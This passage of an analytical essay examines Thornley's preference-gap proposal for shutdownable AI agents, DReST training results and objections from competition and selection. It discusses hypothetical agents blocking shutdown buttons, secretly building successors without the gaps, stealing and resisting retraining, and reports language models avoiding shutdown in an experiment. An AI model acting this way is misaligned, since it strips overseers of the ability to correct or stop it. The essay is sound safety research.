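On a roll of 1 to 4, A earns more than B in a trajectory of the same length. On a 5 or 6, the lengths differ, so the agent has a preference gap between the outcomes. If the agent preferred A to B, as would be natural, it would have the same grounds for preferring B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, which would complete a cycle. Thornley argues that an agent with any preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths would have preferences like these, because they are the clearest cases. An agent without cyclic preferences therefore has no preferences between such lotteries.

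This step therefore needs cycles to be absent, and not only gaps to survive.

In his second step, Thornley claims that a competent agent without a preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. His example is an agent that fetches coffee and chooses at random between two identical cups. If it bribed the barista to hand it the right-hand cup more often, it would waste its user's money, and training would remove the habit. He argues more generally that if a trained agent chooses at random between two outcomes, its user probably doesn't care which one happens.

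That inference is weak in the case that matters, because users of a money-making agent may well care whether it runs long enough to earn more. If the agent chooses between lengths at random, it does so because developers trained it to for safety. An ordinary reward for total earnings would favour Block, which averages 1.8, and so would train the agent to pay for a later shutdown. Thornley's other argument, which doesn't depend on the user, is that it would be odd to let a wheel pick your ice cream on Monday, when you could have chosen the flavour yourself, and then bribe the seller to bias the wheel on Tuesday.

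### Neutrality+

Timestep Dominance does not settle many ordinary choices. Suppose an agent can make $1 now, or invest and make $3 later if it is still running, and there is a 1% chance that shutdown comes before the investment pays. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late, so the agent has a preference gap between the two. If it chooses by flipping a coin, it earns about $1.99 on average, compared with $2.97 if it always invests.

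Selection for earnings would act on that gap, and Thornley wants it closed too. His stronger condition, Neutrality+, has the agent add up its expected utility conditional on each length, without weighting the lengths by how likely they are:

```
value of a lottery = (expected utility if shutdown comes early)
                   + (expected utility if shutdown comes late) + ...
```

Taking the dollar has a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and investing has a score of 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the button example, Leave has a score of 1 + 3 = 4 and Block has a score of 0 + 2 = 2, so it chooses Leave. The agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down, although its beliefs can be accurate.

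The agent needs a common scale to add utilities across lengths. Thornley suggests training it to be indifferent between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of earning $1 before an early shutdown or nothing before a late one. The second gives an even chance of earning nothing before an early shutdown or $1 before a late one. Choosing between them at random might reflect a gap instead of indifference, so training must also make the agent reliably choose a sweetened version of either gamble over the other. The derivation of Neutrality+ also assumes transitivity, a weak form of independence, and complete preferences among lotteries of any single length.

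Agents like this can still protect themselves. A trajectory's length depends on when the shutdown signal arrives. If nobody sends the signal between Monday and Friday, a trajectory in which a car disables a rubbish-collecting robot on Monday is as long as one in which the robot works until Friday. The robot can therefore prefer the second and wait for a break in the traffic.

### Does such an agent still have gaps?

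Thornley points out that Neutrality+ makes preferences complete over lotteries with all the same possible lengths. If a deployed agent only ever chooses among such lotteries, it has complete preferences over everything it could do. Its preference gaps would involve only choices it faces in training, where developers can fix the time of shutdown.

The souring tree therefore doesn't threaten the agent in deployment, so the agent's success there would be weak evidence about whether selection tolerates gaps. Selection would instead act on a consequence of the gaps, which is that the agent disregards how likely each shutdown time is.

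That disregard can be exploited. Thornley acknowledges in a footnote that agents following Timestep Dominance violate independence, and he gives an example with three lotteries, stated here in dollars. Lottery X resembles leaving the shutdown button alone, and lottery Y resembles blocking it.

| Option | Average if shutdown comes early | Average if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
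| X | 1 | 6 | 20% |
| Y | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| Z | Never happens | 1 | 100% |
| Coin toss between X and Z | 1 | 1.83 | 60% |
| Coin toss between Y and Z | 1 | 2.78 | 90% |

The agent prefers X to Y, but it prefers the toss between Y and Z to the toss between X and Z, because Y adds more of the good late outcomes to dilute the poor ones from Z. A money pump can exploit this kind of reversal without assuming completeness. Suppose the agent holds the toss between Y and Z. A trader threatens to offer it X in place of Y if the toss lands on Y, unless it agrees to pay him a fee later if it is still running. The agent knows it would accept X, which would leave it with the toss it likes less, so it will pay up to 94 cents to prevent the offer, even though it could have kept its toss for free by refusing X.

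At the maximum fee, the trader collects about 85 cents on average, not much less than the $1 that the agent with cyclic preferences paid in advance. Thornley worries that such threats could lead an agent to change its preferences so that it prefers Y to X, and so resist shutdown. He replies that changing its own preferences is likely to be difficult and take a lot of resources, and that humans can make it harder. He also expects an agent that doesn't care when it is shut down to use whichever method of changing them takes the fewest resources, which will usually be one that people can see. This seems plausible for an agent acting alone, but it doesn't cover changes made by developers or a training process.

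The same structure can give the agent a reason to commit in advance to resisting shutdown if it gets good news, for example by building a robot to resist on its behalf. Thornley again relies on the fact that doing so uses up resources.

In another awkward case, an agent that resists shutdown and survives takes this as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects ten paperclips later instead of two. Timestep Dominance doesn't settle whether it resists. Neutrality+, with both lengths on the same scale, favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost nothing into resisting. In his numbers, it becomes only 0.01 percentage points more likely to avoid an early shutdown.

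### Putting obedience first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, from December 2025, also combines incomplete preferences with a solution to the shutdown problem, but the incomplete preferences belong to the human. People who must choose between options they can't compare will sometimes reverse their choices. An AI that learns from those choices will take people for irrational, which can weaken its reason to defer to them. For shutdown, the proposal relies on a strict order of priority. Utilities are normally Archimedean, which means that enough of a small good can outweigh any large one. Under the proposal, no amount of success at a task can make up for ignoring an instruction to shut down. Such a ranking can be complete and transitive, so it doesn't depend on gaps surviving. It does violate continuity, though, and Gustafsson's example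 of the person who would never risk death for a candy bar suggests why that is a problem. The agent would give up any amount of useful work to remove even a tiny chance of disobeying. Developers would also have to train this priority reliably, and the paper acknowledges that preferences which depend on the current instruction are hard to learn from data.

### A reward for choosing at random

Training for POST uses Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and can't remember earlier rounds. If it has already chosen a trajectory length more often than chance would predict, it earns less for choosing that length again.

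The games are gridworlds, simple mazes in which an agent moves from cell to cell collecting coins. Each has a default time of shutdown and a button that delays it. In one, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. Cullen and colleagues give the reward for a coin of value c in round i as:

```
reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m
```

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the largest total the agent could collect at that length. Because of the division by m, the agent earns as much for the coin worth 2 on the short trajectory as for the coin worth 4 on the long one.

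Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9 and the series to 32 rounds. With two lengths, an agent that always presses the button earns a full reward of 1 in the first round but only about 0.2 in the last, for a total of about 15.9. An agent that presses it with 50% probability each round earns about 32.7. Strict alternation would earn about 32.9, but the agent would have to remember its last choice. Without that memory, the best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible at that length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that every policy that maximises this reward does both perfectly, for any series of more than one round.

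They measure the two kinds of behaviour separately:

- **Neutrality** is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's distribution over lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.
- **Usefulness** is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it chose.

An agent that always presses the button and takes the coin worth 4 scores 1 on Usefulness and 0 on Neutrality. An agent that presses it half the time and takes the best coin either way scores 1 on both. It collects only 3 on average, though, so Usefulness doesn't register the coins an agent forgoes by choosing a short trajectory. (*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects to what it calls a high safety tax on performance.)

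### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues began with agents that learned a table of actions for a single gridworld. Thornley reports that the method worked in this simple setting, but such agents can't show whether the behaviour carries over to mazes they have never seen.

Cullen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 gridworlds, and tested them on 200 others with new designs. They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar situations, each with five options. For comparison, they trained ordinary agents whose only reward was the value of the coins.

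| Agent trained with DReST | Usefulness in new situations | Neutrality in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The gridworld agents scored 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher on Usefulness than the ordinary agents, so the ordinary agents must have scored about 0.67 and 0.64. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising their training mazes. The higher scores are encouraging, since it was far from obvious that such an odd reward would work with these algorithms.

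The Neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that chose one length 79% of the time and the other 21% in every maze would score about 0.75. But POST doesn't require an even split. Thornley's argument from POST to Neutrality+ requires only that the agent's choice of length is genuinely random, which is also why a rough estimate of m is good enough in the reward.

A later version of the work tests behaviour closer to what matters for shutdown. Cullen and colleagues put two fine-tuned language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in situations unlike those in training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

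| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, 0.30 | 59%, 1% |
| Llama | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

The models had learned only to randomise over lengths, yet they also became less willing to pay. They still paid about a quarter of the time, though, whereas an agent that followed Timestep Dominance would never pay. They may have learned to spread their choices more widely without learning that influencing shutdown is worth nothing to them.

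### What random choice shows

Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent that chooses lengths at random lacks a preference between them, but it could be indifferent rather than have a preference gap. To find a gap, an experimenter needs the three comparisons from the sweetening test, and the gridworlds supply two of them. A successful agent reliably takes the long trajectory with the coin worth 4 over the long one with the coin worth 2, and chooses at random between the better long trajectory and the short one. No maze offers only the worse long trajectory and the short one. Because the agents stayed fairly random across mazes with different coins, a gap is the more likely explanation, but the Neutrality score can't confirm it, since the score is the same whether an agent leans towards long trajectories or short ones. If the agents pressed the button more often when it led to a better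 coin, they might have a complete ranking and be making noisy choices.

The agent's random choices could also be explained without a gap in its goals, because an ordinary reward maximiser with no memory should choose at random under this reward. If it could remember earlier rounds, it would plan its choices to earn more. For example, choosing one length for the first 16 rounds and the other for the last 16 earns about 36.9, while choosing at random earns about 32.7. An agent that didn't care about length would have no reason to plan, so an experimenter could test between the two explanations by restoring the agent's memory after training. It would be even more useful to test whether the agent would give up reward to change its shutdown time when no further rounds follow.

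Whatever the agents have learned, DReST changes the direction of selection. Ordinary training is at best neutral towards gaps, as when an agent follows the Caprice rule in a souring tree. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, it selects against them, because an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while one that presses it at random half the time collects 3 on average. At the exposure rate used in the earlier selection model, that difference would reduce the random agent's share from 50% to 1% in about 460 rounds. Under DReST, the agent that always presses the button gets only about half as much reward as the random one.

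Developers therefore don't need gaps to survive selection while this reward stays in place, but they do once they train the same agent with an ordinary reward or release it to compete with agents that never had gaps.

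## Would competition remove the gaps that keep an agent shutdownable?

Suppose developers train an agent with DReST until it satisfies POST, then release it to earn money alongside rivals that maximise their expected earnings. Its preference gaps could cost it money, and the agent or its developers could close them. Only some of these pressures against the gaps require someone to exploit the agent, and they vary considerably in strength.

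### Offers between trajectory lengths

Because POST gaps have no size limit, a careless agent could lose any amount in a souring tree. Suppose a customer offers the agent $10 to finish at midnight. If the agent refuses, the customer will let it choose that evening between finishing at midnight for $1 and running until Friday for $10. An agent that flips a coin at both choices has a one-in-four chance of finishing at midnight for $1 after turning down $10 to finish at the same time.

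Memory within the run is enough to prevent this loss. In the evening, the agent remembers that it turned down $10 for finishing at midnight, and the Caprice rule then forbids taking the $1. DReST training wipes the agent's memory between runs, but both choices fall within one run. If the customer instead raises the midnight offer in the evening, the agent also needs foresight, or it may accept $10 too soon.

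The example assumes that the customer can guarantee when shutdown comes. But if, as Thornley argues, competent agents assign some probability to every possible shutdown time, then every offer has one payoff if shutdown comes at midnight and another if it comes on Friday. If each offer pays the same in both cases, the $1 offer is worse than the others in both, and an agent that follows Timestep Dominance refuses it without having to remember anything. Souring trees therefore create little pressure to remove these gaps outside training.

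### Bets on the agent's own shutdown

Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, raises the opposite worry, that an agent designed to be both useful and shutdownable will have cyclic preferences. The proof uses two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected payoff.
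- **Weak indifference.** If one action does better than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, even if the actions change how likely the event is.

An agent seems to need the first condition to be useful and the second to not care about shutdown. With two possible shutdown times, an agent that follows Timestep Dominance satisfies the second.

Audere's example concerns bets on a war, but it also applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent can do a job that pleases its operators or one that annoys them, in which case they will probably shut it down early. It must also bet on whether shutdown will come early or late. A correct bet pays $10, and the bookmaker charges $1 for whichever bet is more likely to win.

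| Action | Chance of late shutdown | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoy, bet on late | 10% | $0 | $10 | $1 |
| Annoy, bet on early | 10% | $9 | −$1 | $8 |
| Please, bet on early | 90% | $10 | $0 | $1 |
| Please, bet on late | 90% | −$1 | $9 | $8 |

The first condition implies that the agent prefers the second action to the first and the fourth to the third. The second condition implies that it prefers the third to the second and the first to the fourth, because the preferred action in each pair pays $1 more in every column. Its preferences therefore form a cycle through all four actions.

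Thornley writes in *The shutdown problem* that work remains on this theorem, but that he thinks the challenge can be overcome. Neutrality+, the condition he derived later, avoids the cycle by giving up sane pure bets. It adds the two payoff columns without weighting them, so the actions score 10, 8, 10 and 8. The agent is indifferent between the first and third actions and prefers both to the other two. Its preferences are transitive, but it earns $1 on average when it could have earned $8.

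The theorem therefore shows that avoiding cycles is expensive for a POST agent, not that the agent must have them. If one choice in a hundred exposes the flaw, as in the earlier selection model, a $7 loss would cut the agent's share from 50% to 1% in about 66 rounds, compared with 153 for the agent with cyclic preferences. If developers trained an agent to satisfy both conditions and it acquired the cycle, selection for earnings would favour keeping the sensible bets and dropping the indifference to shutdown.

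A trader could exploit the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance of late shutdown, and he offers a bet that pays the agent's user $10 if shutdown comes late and costs her $9 if it comes early. An agent that follows Neutrality+ accepts, because $10 is more than $9, and its user loses $7.10 on average. Memory doesn't help, since there is only one offer. Ordinary purchases can exploit the weakness too. An agent that operators will almost certainly switch off this week might buy a year's software licence, because the agent gives the unlikely long run as much weight as the short one.

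Developers can reduce the damage because, as Thornley points out, training can set the relative scales of utility at different lengths however they like. If a dollar before an early shutdown counted nine times as much as a dollar before a late one, the agent would refuse the trader's bet. But the weights stay fixed while the real odds change. Even if late shutdown became 90% likely, the same agent would accept a bet that pays $10 if shutdown is early and costs $80 if it is late. Anyone with information about the operators' plans that the weights don't reflect can profit from this.

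This seems a more serious vulnerability than any souring tree, but somebody must still offer the agent the bets, or it must face an ordinary decision that resembles one.

### Coins the agent leaves behind

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to POST without assuming that anyone exploits the agent. His example is a gridworld in which a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. In five steps, the agent can collect both coins in the maze. If it can reach only one in two steps, an ordinary reward maximiser presses the button every time and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average, though both agents score 1 on Usefulness.

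Thorstad then makes more coins available during the longer run, so the difference can be as large as we like. The table uses the same selection model and treats a coin as a dollar.

| Coins in the long run | Ordinary agent | Neutral agent | Rounds for the neutral agent to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 920 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 153 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 9 |

At seven coins, selection removes the neutral agent as quickly as the agent that goes round a cycle. The asymmetry thesis doesn't protect the neutral agent's preference gap, because the agent incurs the loss in a single choice. The agent doesn't prefer a long run with a hundred coins to a short run with one coin, so it hasn't followed a dominated strategy, and no policy for choosing carefully would help it.

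Thorstad compares the agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because, whether or not he is jailed for nonpayment, he will prefer to have kept the money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replied to the similar case of the smashed windshield that a POST agent has no preference for the longer run. This defends the agent's consistency, but an agent that presses the button still ends up with more coins.

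As with the job-seeker's two careers, though, selection could make the agent much more likely to choose long runs without closing the gap. An agent that pressed the button 99% of the time would lose only about one coin in a hundred on average, and its share would take about 460 rounds to fall to 1%. Cullen and colleagues rewarded their agents for an even split, so it is an open question whether an agent with such uneven odds would still refuse to pay for a longer run.

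The shortfall is larger under Thornley's account of deployment. Suppose pressing the button raises the chance of the long run from 10% to 90% and costs the agent one cent. If the long run yields a hundred coins and the short run yields one, an agent that presses collects about 90 on average. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance never presses, because pressing costs a cent whichever run occurs, so it collects about 11 on average. A neutral agent that chose lengths at random would have collected at least half of the coins on average.

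This loss matters most where an agent can extend its own run and its operators can't or won't extend it themselves. A user who wants the other coins can leave the agent running. But a developer who hopes to sell an agent that works unattended for months may not want to rely on users to keep it running.

### Investments, accidents and bribes

Defenders of the proposal can fairly say that the restriction is narrower than it sounds. Timestep Dominance allows an agent to invest, as in the earlier choice between $1 now and $3 later. Neutrality+ is one way to make such choices. *The shutdown problem* suggests another, maximising the expected total among undominated options, which favours investing when early shutdown is unlikely.

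It would also recover Thorstad's coins if pressing the button cost nothing. Neither option would dominate the other, so the agent would press the button to raise its expected total. But for the same reason, it would block its shutdown whenever blocking cost nothing. An agent following Neutrality+ would be indifferent in both cases. A rule that earns more by taking chances to run longer also gives the agent more reason to take them when its operators object.

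Like the robot that waits for a break in the traffic, the agent can still protect itself from crashes, power cuts and hackers, because these dangers don't affect when the shutdown signal arrives.

Competitors can stop such an agent more easily by getting its operators to shut it down. Thornley accepts that agents like this will be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn $1 at the first step by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns $1 at every later step until shutdown. If its operators don't shut it down at step 2, they shut it down at step 100. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of shutdown at step 2 is 10% if it works and 90% if it steals.

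| Action | Total if shut down at step 2 | Total if shut down at step 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $99 | $89.20 |
| Steal | $2 | $100 | $11.80 |

Stealing is better in both columns, so the agent steals. A rival could exploit this by offering the agent a cent more than it earns from honest work if it does something that will make its operators switch it off. Thornley raises the possibility that other agents could manipulate such an agent at very little cost, but says he hasn't given these interactions much thought.

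He also argues that recklessness can't be separated from shutdownability. Suppose operators are about to shut the agent down, and it can spend $1 to disable the button. Disabling the button could have the same possible earnings as working does in the table, and leaving it alone could have the same possible earnings as stealing. An agent that cares only about earnings must therefore either steal in the table's case or disable the button in this one.

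His remedy is to shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, and this retraining doesn't affect its choice about the button. That works for kinds of misconduct developers have identified. But the agent still generally disregards being switched off, which would be a steady disadvantage in a market where misbehaving agents lose their jobs.

### Would the agent close its own gaps?

Thornley worried that an agent might close its gaps because it has no reason to protect them. In *The shutdown problem*, he suggests that Timestep Dominance might prevent this. Changing its preferences would use up at least a little of the agent's time or computation, and a new preference between lengths wouldn't help it earn more at any length.

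The button example supports him. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets 1 unit if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. Suppose it spends 0.1 to give itself a preference for late shutdown. If it then leaves the button alone, it gets 0.9 or 2.9. If it acts on its new preference and blocks the button, it gets −0.1 or 1.9. Both plans give it less than leaving its preferences and the button alone, whether shutdown comes early or late. This holds however likely the plans make a late shutdown, so the agent keeps its gap.

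The agent would even have a reason to keep the gap, which is better than merely lacking a reason to change. If someone were about to give it a preference for late shutdown, it could foresee that it would then waste a unit blocking the button and end up with 0 or 2. Giving up 0.2 to prevent the change would leave it with 0.8 or 2.8.

The protection fails when the gaps cost the agent something in one of the columns. The trader described earlier can charge a POST agent up to 94 cents, payable only if the agent is still running, for withdrawing a threat to offer it X in place of Y. If the agent started to care about when it was shut down, it would refuse X, and the threat would be worthless. If changing its preferences cost 10 cents, the agent would end up with 90 cents with early shutdown and $2.68 with late shutdown. If it instead paid the trader's maximum fee, it would end up with $1 and $1.84.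 Neither plan dominates the other. An agent following Neutrality+ adds the columns, so it would choose the change, by $3.58 to $2.84. It would do so at any cost below 47 cents, unless the new preference would also lose it money in other situations.

Real agents may also follow the rule only roughly. The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained still gave something up to influence shutdown about a quarter of the time, so they might do the same to change their preferences.

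The gaps could also disappear if the agent built successors that lacked them. Thornley answers that an agent can easily copy itself, and that the copies would share its neutrality. To build a capable agent without that neutrality, it would probably have to run its own training process, which people could watch for.

A reviewer commenting on *The shutdown problem* was less confident. He imagines an agent that wants paperclips and can build its successor openly or in secret. If nobody shuts the agent down before it finishes, people who know about the successor will fight it, so secrecy is better in that case. Timestep Dominance therefore doesn't rule out secrecy. Thornley replied that if the agent works openly and nobody shuts it down, that is evidence that people are willing to cooperate, which makes openness more attractive. Which effect is larger would depend on the situation. If even a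 few successors without preference gaps got out, selection would favour them, because they could keep working after people had shut down the agents that built them.

None of this protects the gaps from developers. The proposal aims to make an agent neutral about shutdown, so that it won't use resources to avoid being switched off and retrained. If a company decides that the gaps cost too much, the agent won't resist their removal.

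### Resistance that costs nothing

Trammelling seems a weak threat to the agent's refusal to resist shutdown, since it leaves strict preferences intact. But the agent strictly prefers not to resist only when it would have to give something up to do so. Thornley describes an agent that builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. The agent gives up nothing to avoid shutdown, so Timestep Dominance doesn't rule this out. He thinks this is easy to deal with, because operators can have several ways to shut the agent down, and it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

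Selection can spread a trait that first appeared by chance. Suppose 1% of agents have some harmless-looking habit that makes them impossible to switch off, and in every round operators shut down a tenth of the agents without it and replace them with copies of randomly chosen remaining agents. Agents with the habit would make up half the population after about 44 rounds, and every one of them could still have all its preference gaps. Operators would presumably notice that some agents weren't shutting down, but to stop the spread they would have to investigate those failures instead of just copying whatever was still running.

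### Is a complete agent easier to build?

Another objection to the proposal applies even if preference gaps cause the agent no loss. Some critics argue that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, there is an equally capable agent with complete preferences that is simpler and more natural. The agent with complete preferences needs neither the Caprice rule nor Dynamic Strong Maximality to avoid dominated strategies.

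For POST agents, the second agent is one that follows Neutrality+ but multiplies the expected utility at each length by the probability of that length before adding the results. This would make it an ordinary expected utility maximiser. It would no longer make bad bets on shutdown, act recklessly or forgo coins, but it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

Training won't necessarily find a complete agent just because one exists. Thornley argues that POST is simple too, and that developers can instil it with a small change to the reward. But someone has to make that change and keep making it, whereas ordinary rewards for earnings already favour the complete agent.

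Developers may also think a cheaper safeguard, such as telling models to comply with shutdown, is good enough. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which 13 language models were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

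He takes this as a reason to find out how serious shutdown resistance is before paying the safety tax. Little was at stake in the experiment, so it is weak evidence about agents with something to gain from staying on. Even so, a developer who can add a sentence to a prompt for free has less reason to accept lower earnings.

Thornley notes that an agent has to be useful as well as shutdownable, because otherwise some developer might choose to build one that is useful but not shutdownable. Developers have the same incentive when a shutdownable agent is useful but earns less. Each developer who keeps the gaps bears the whole loss, while much of the benefit of avoiding an agent that nobody can switch off goes to other people. The gaps are more likely to last if customers or regulators require every developer to keep them.
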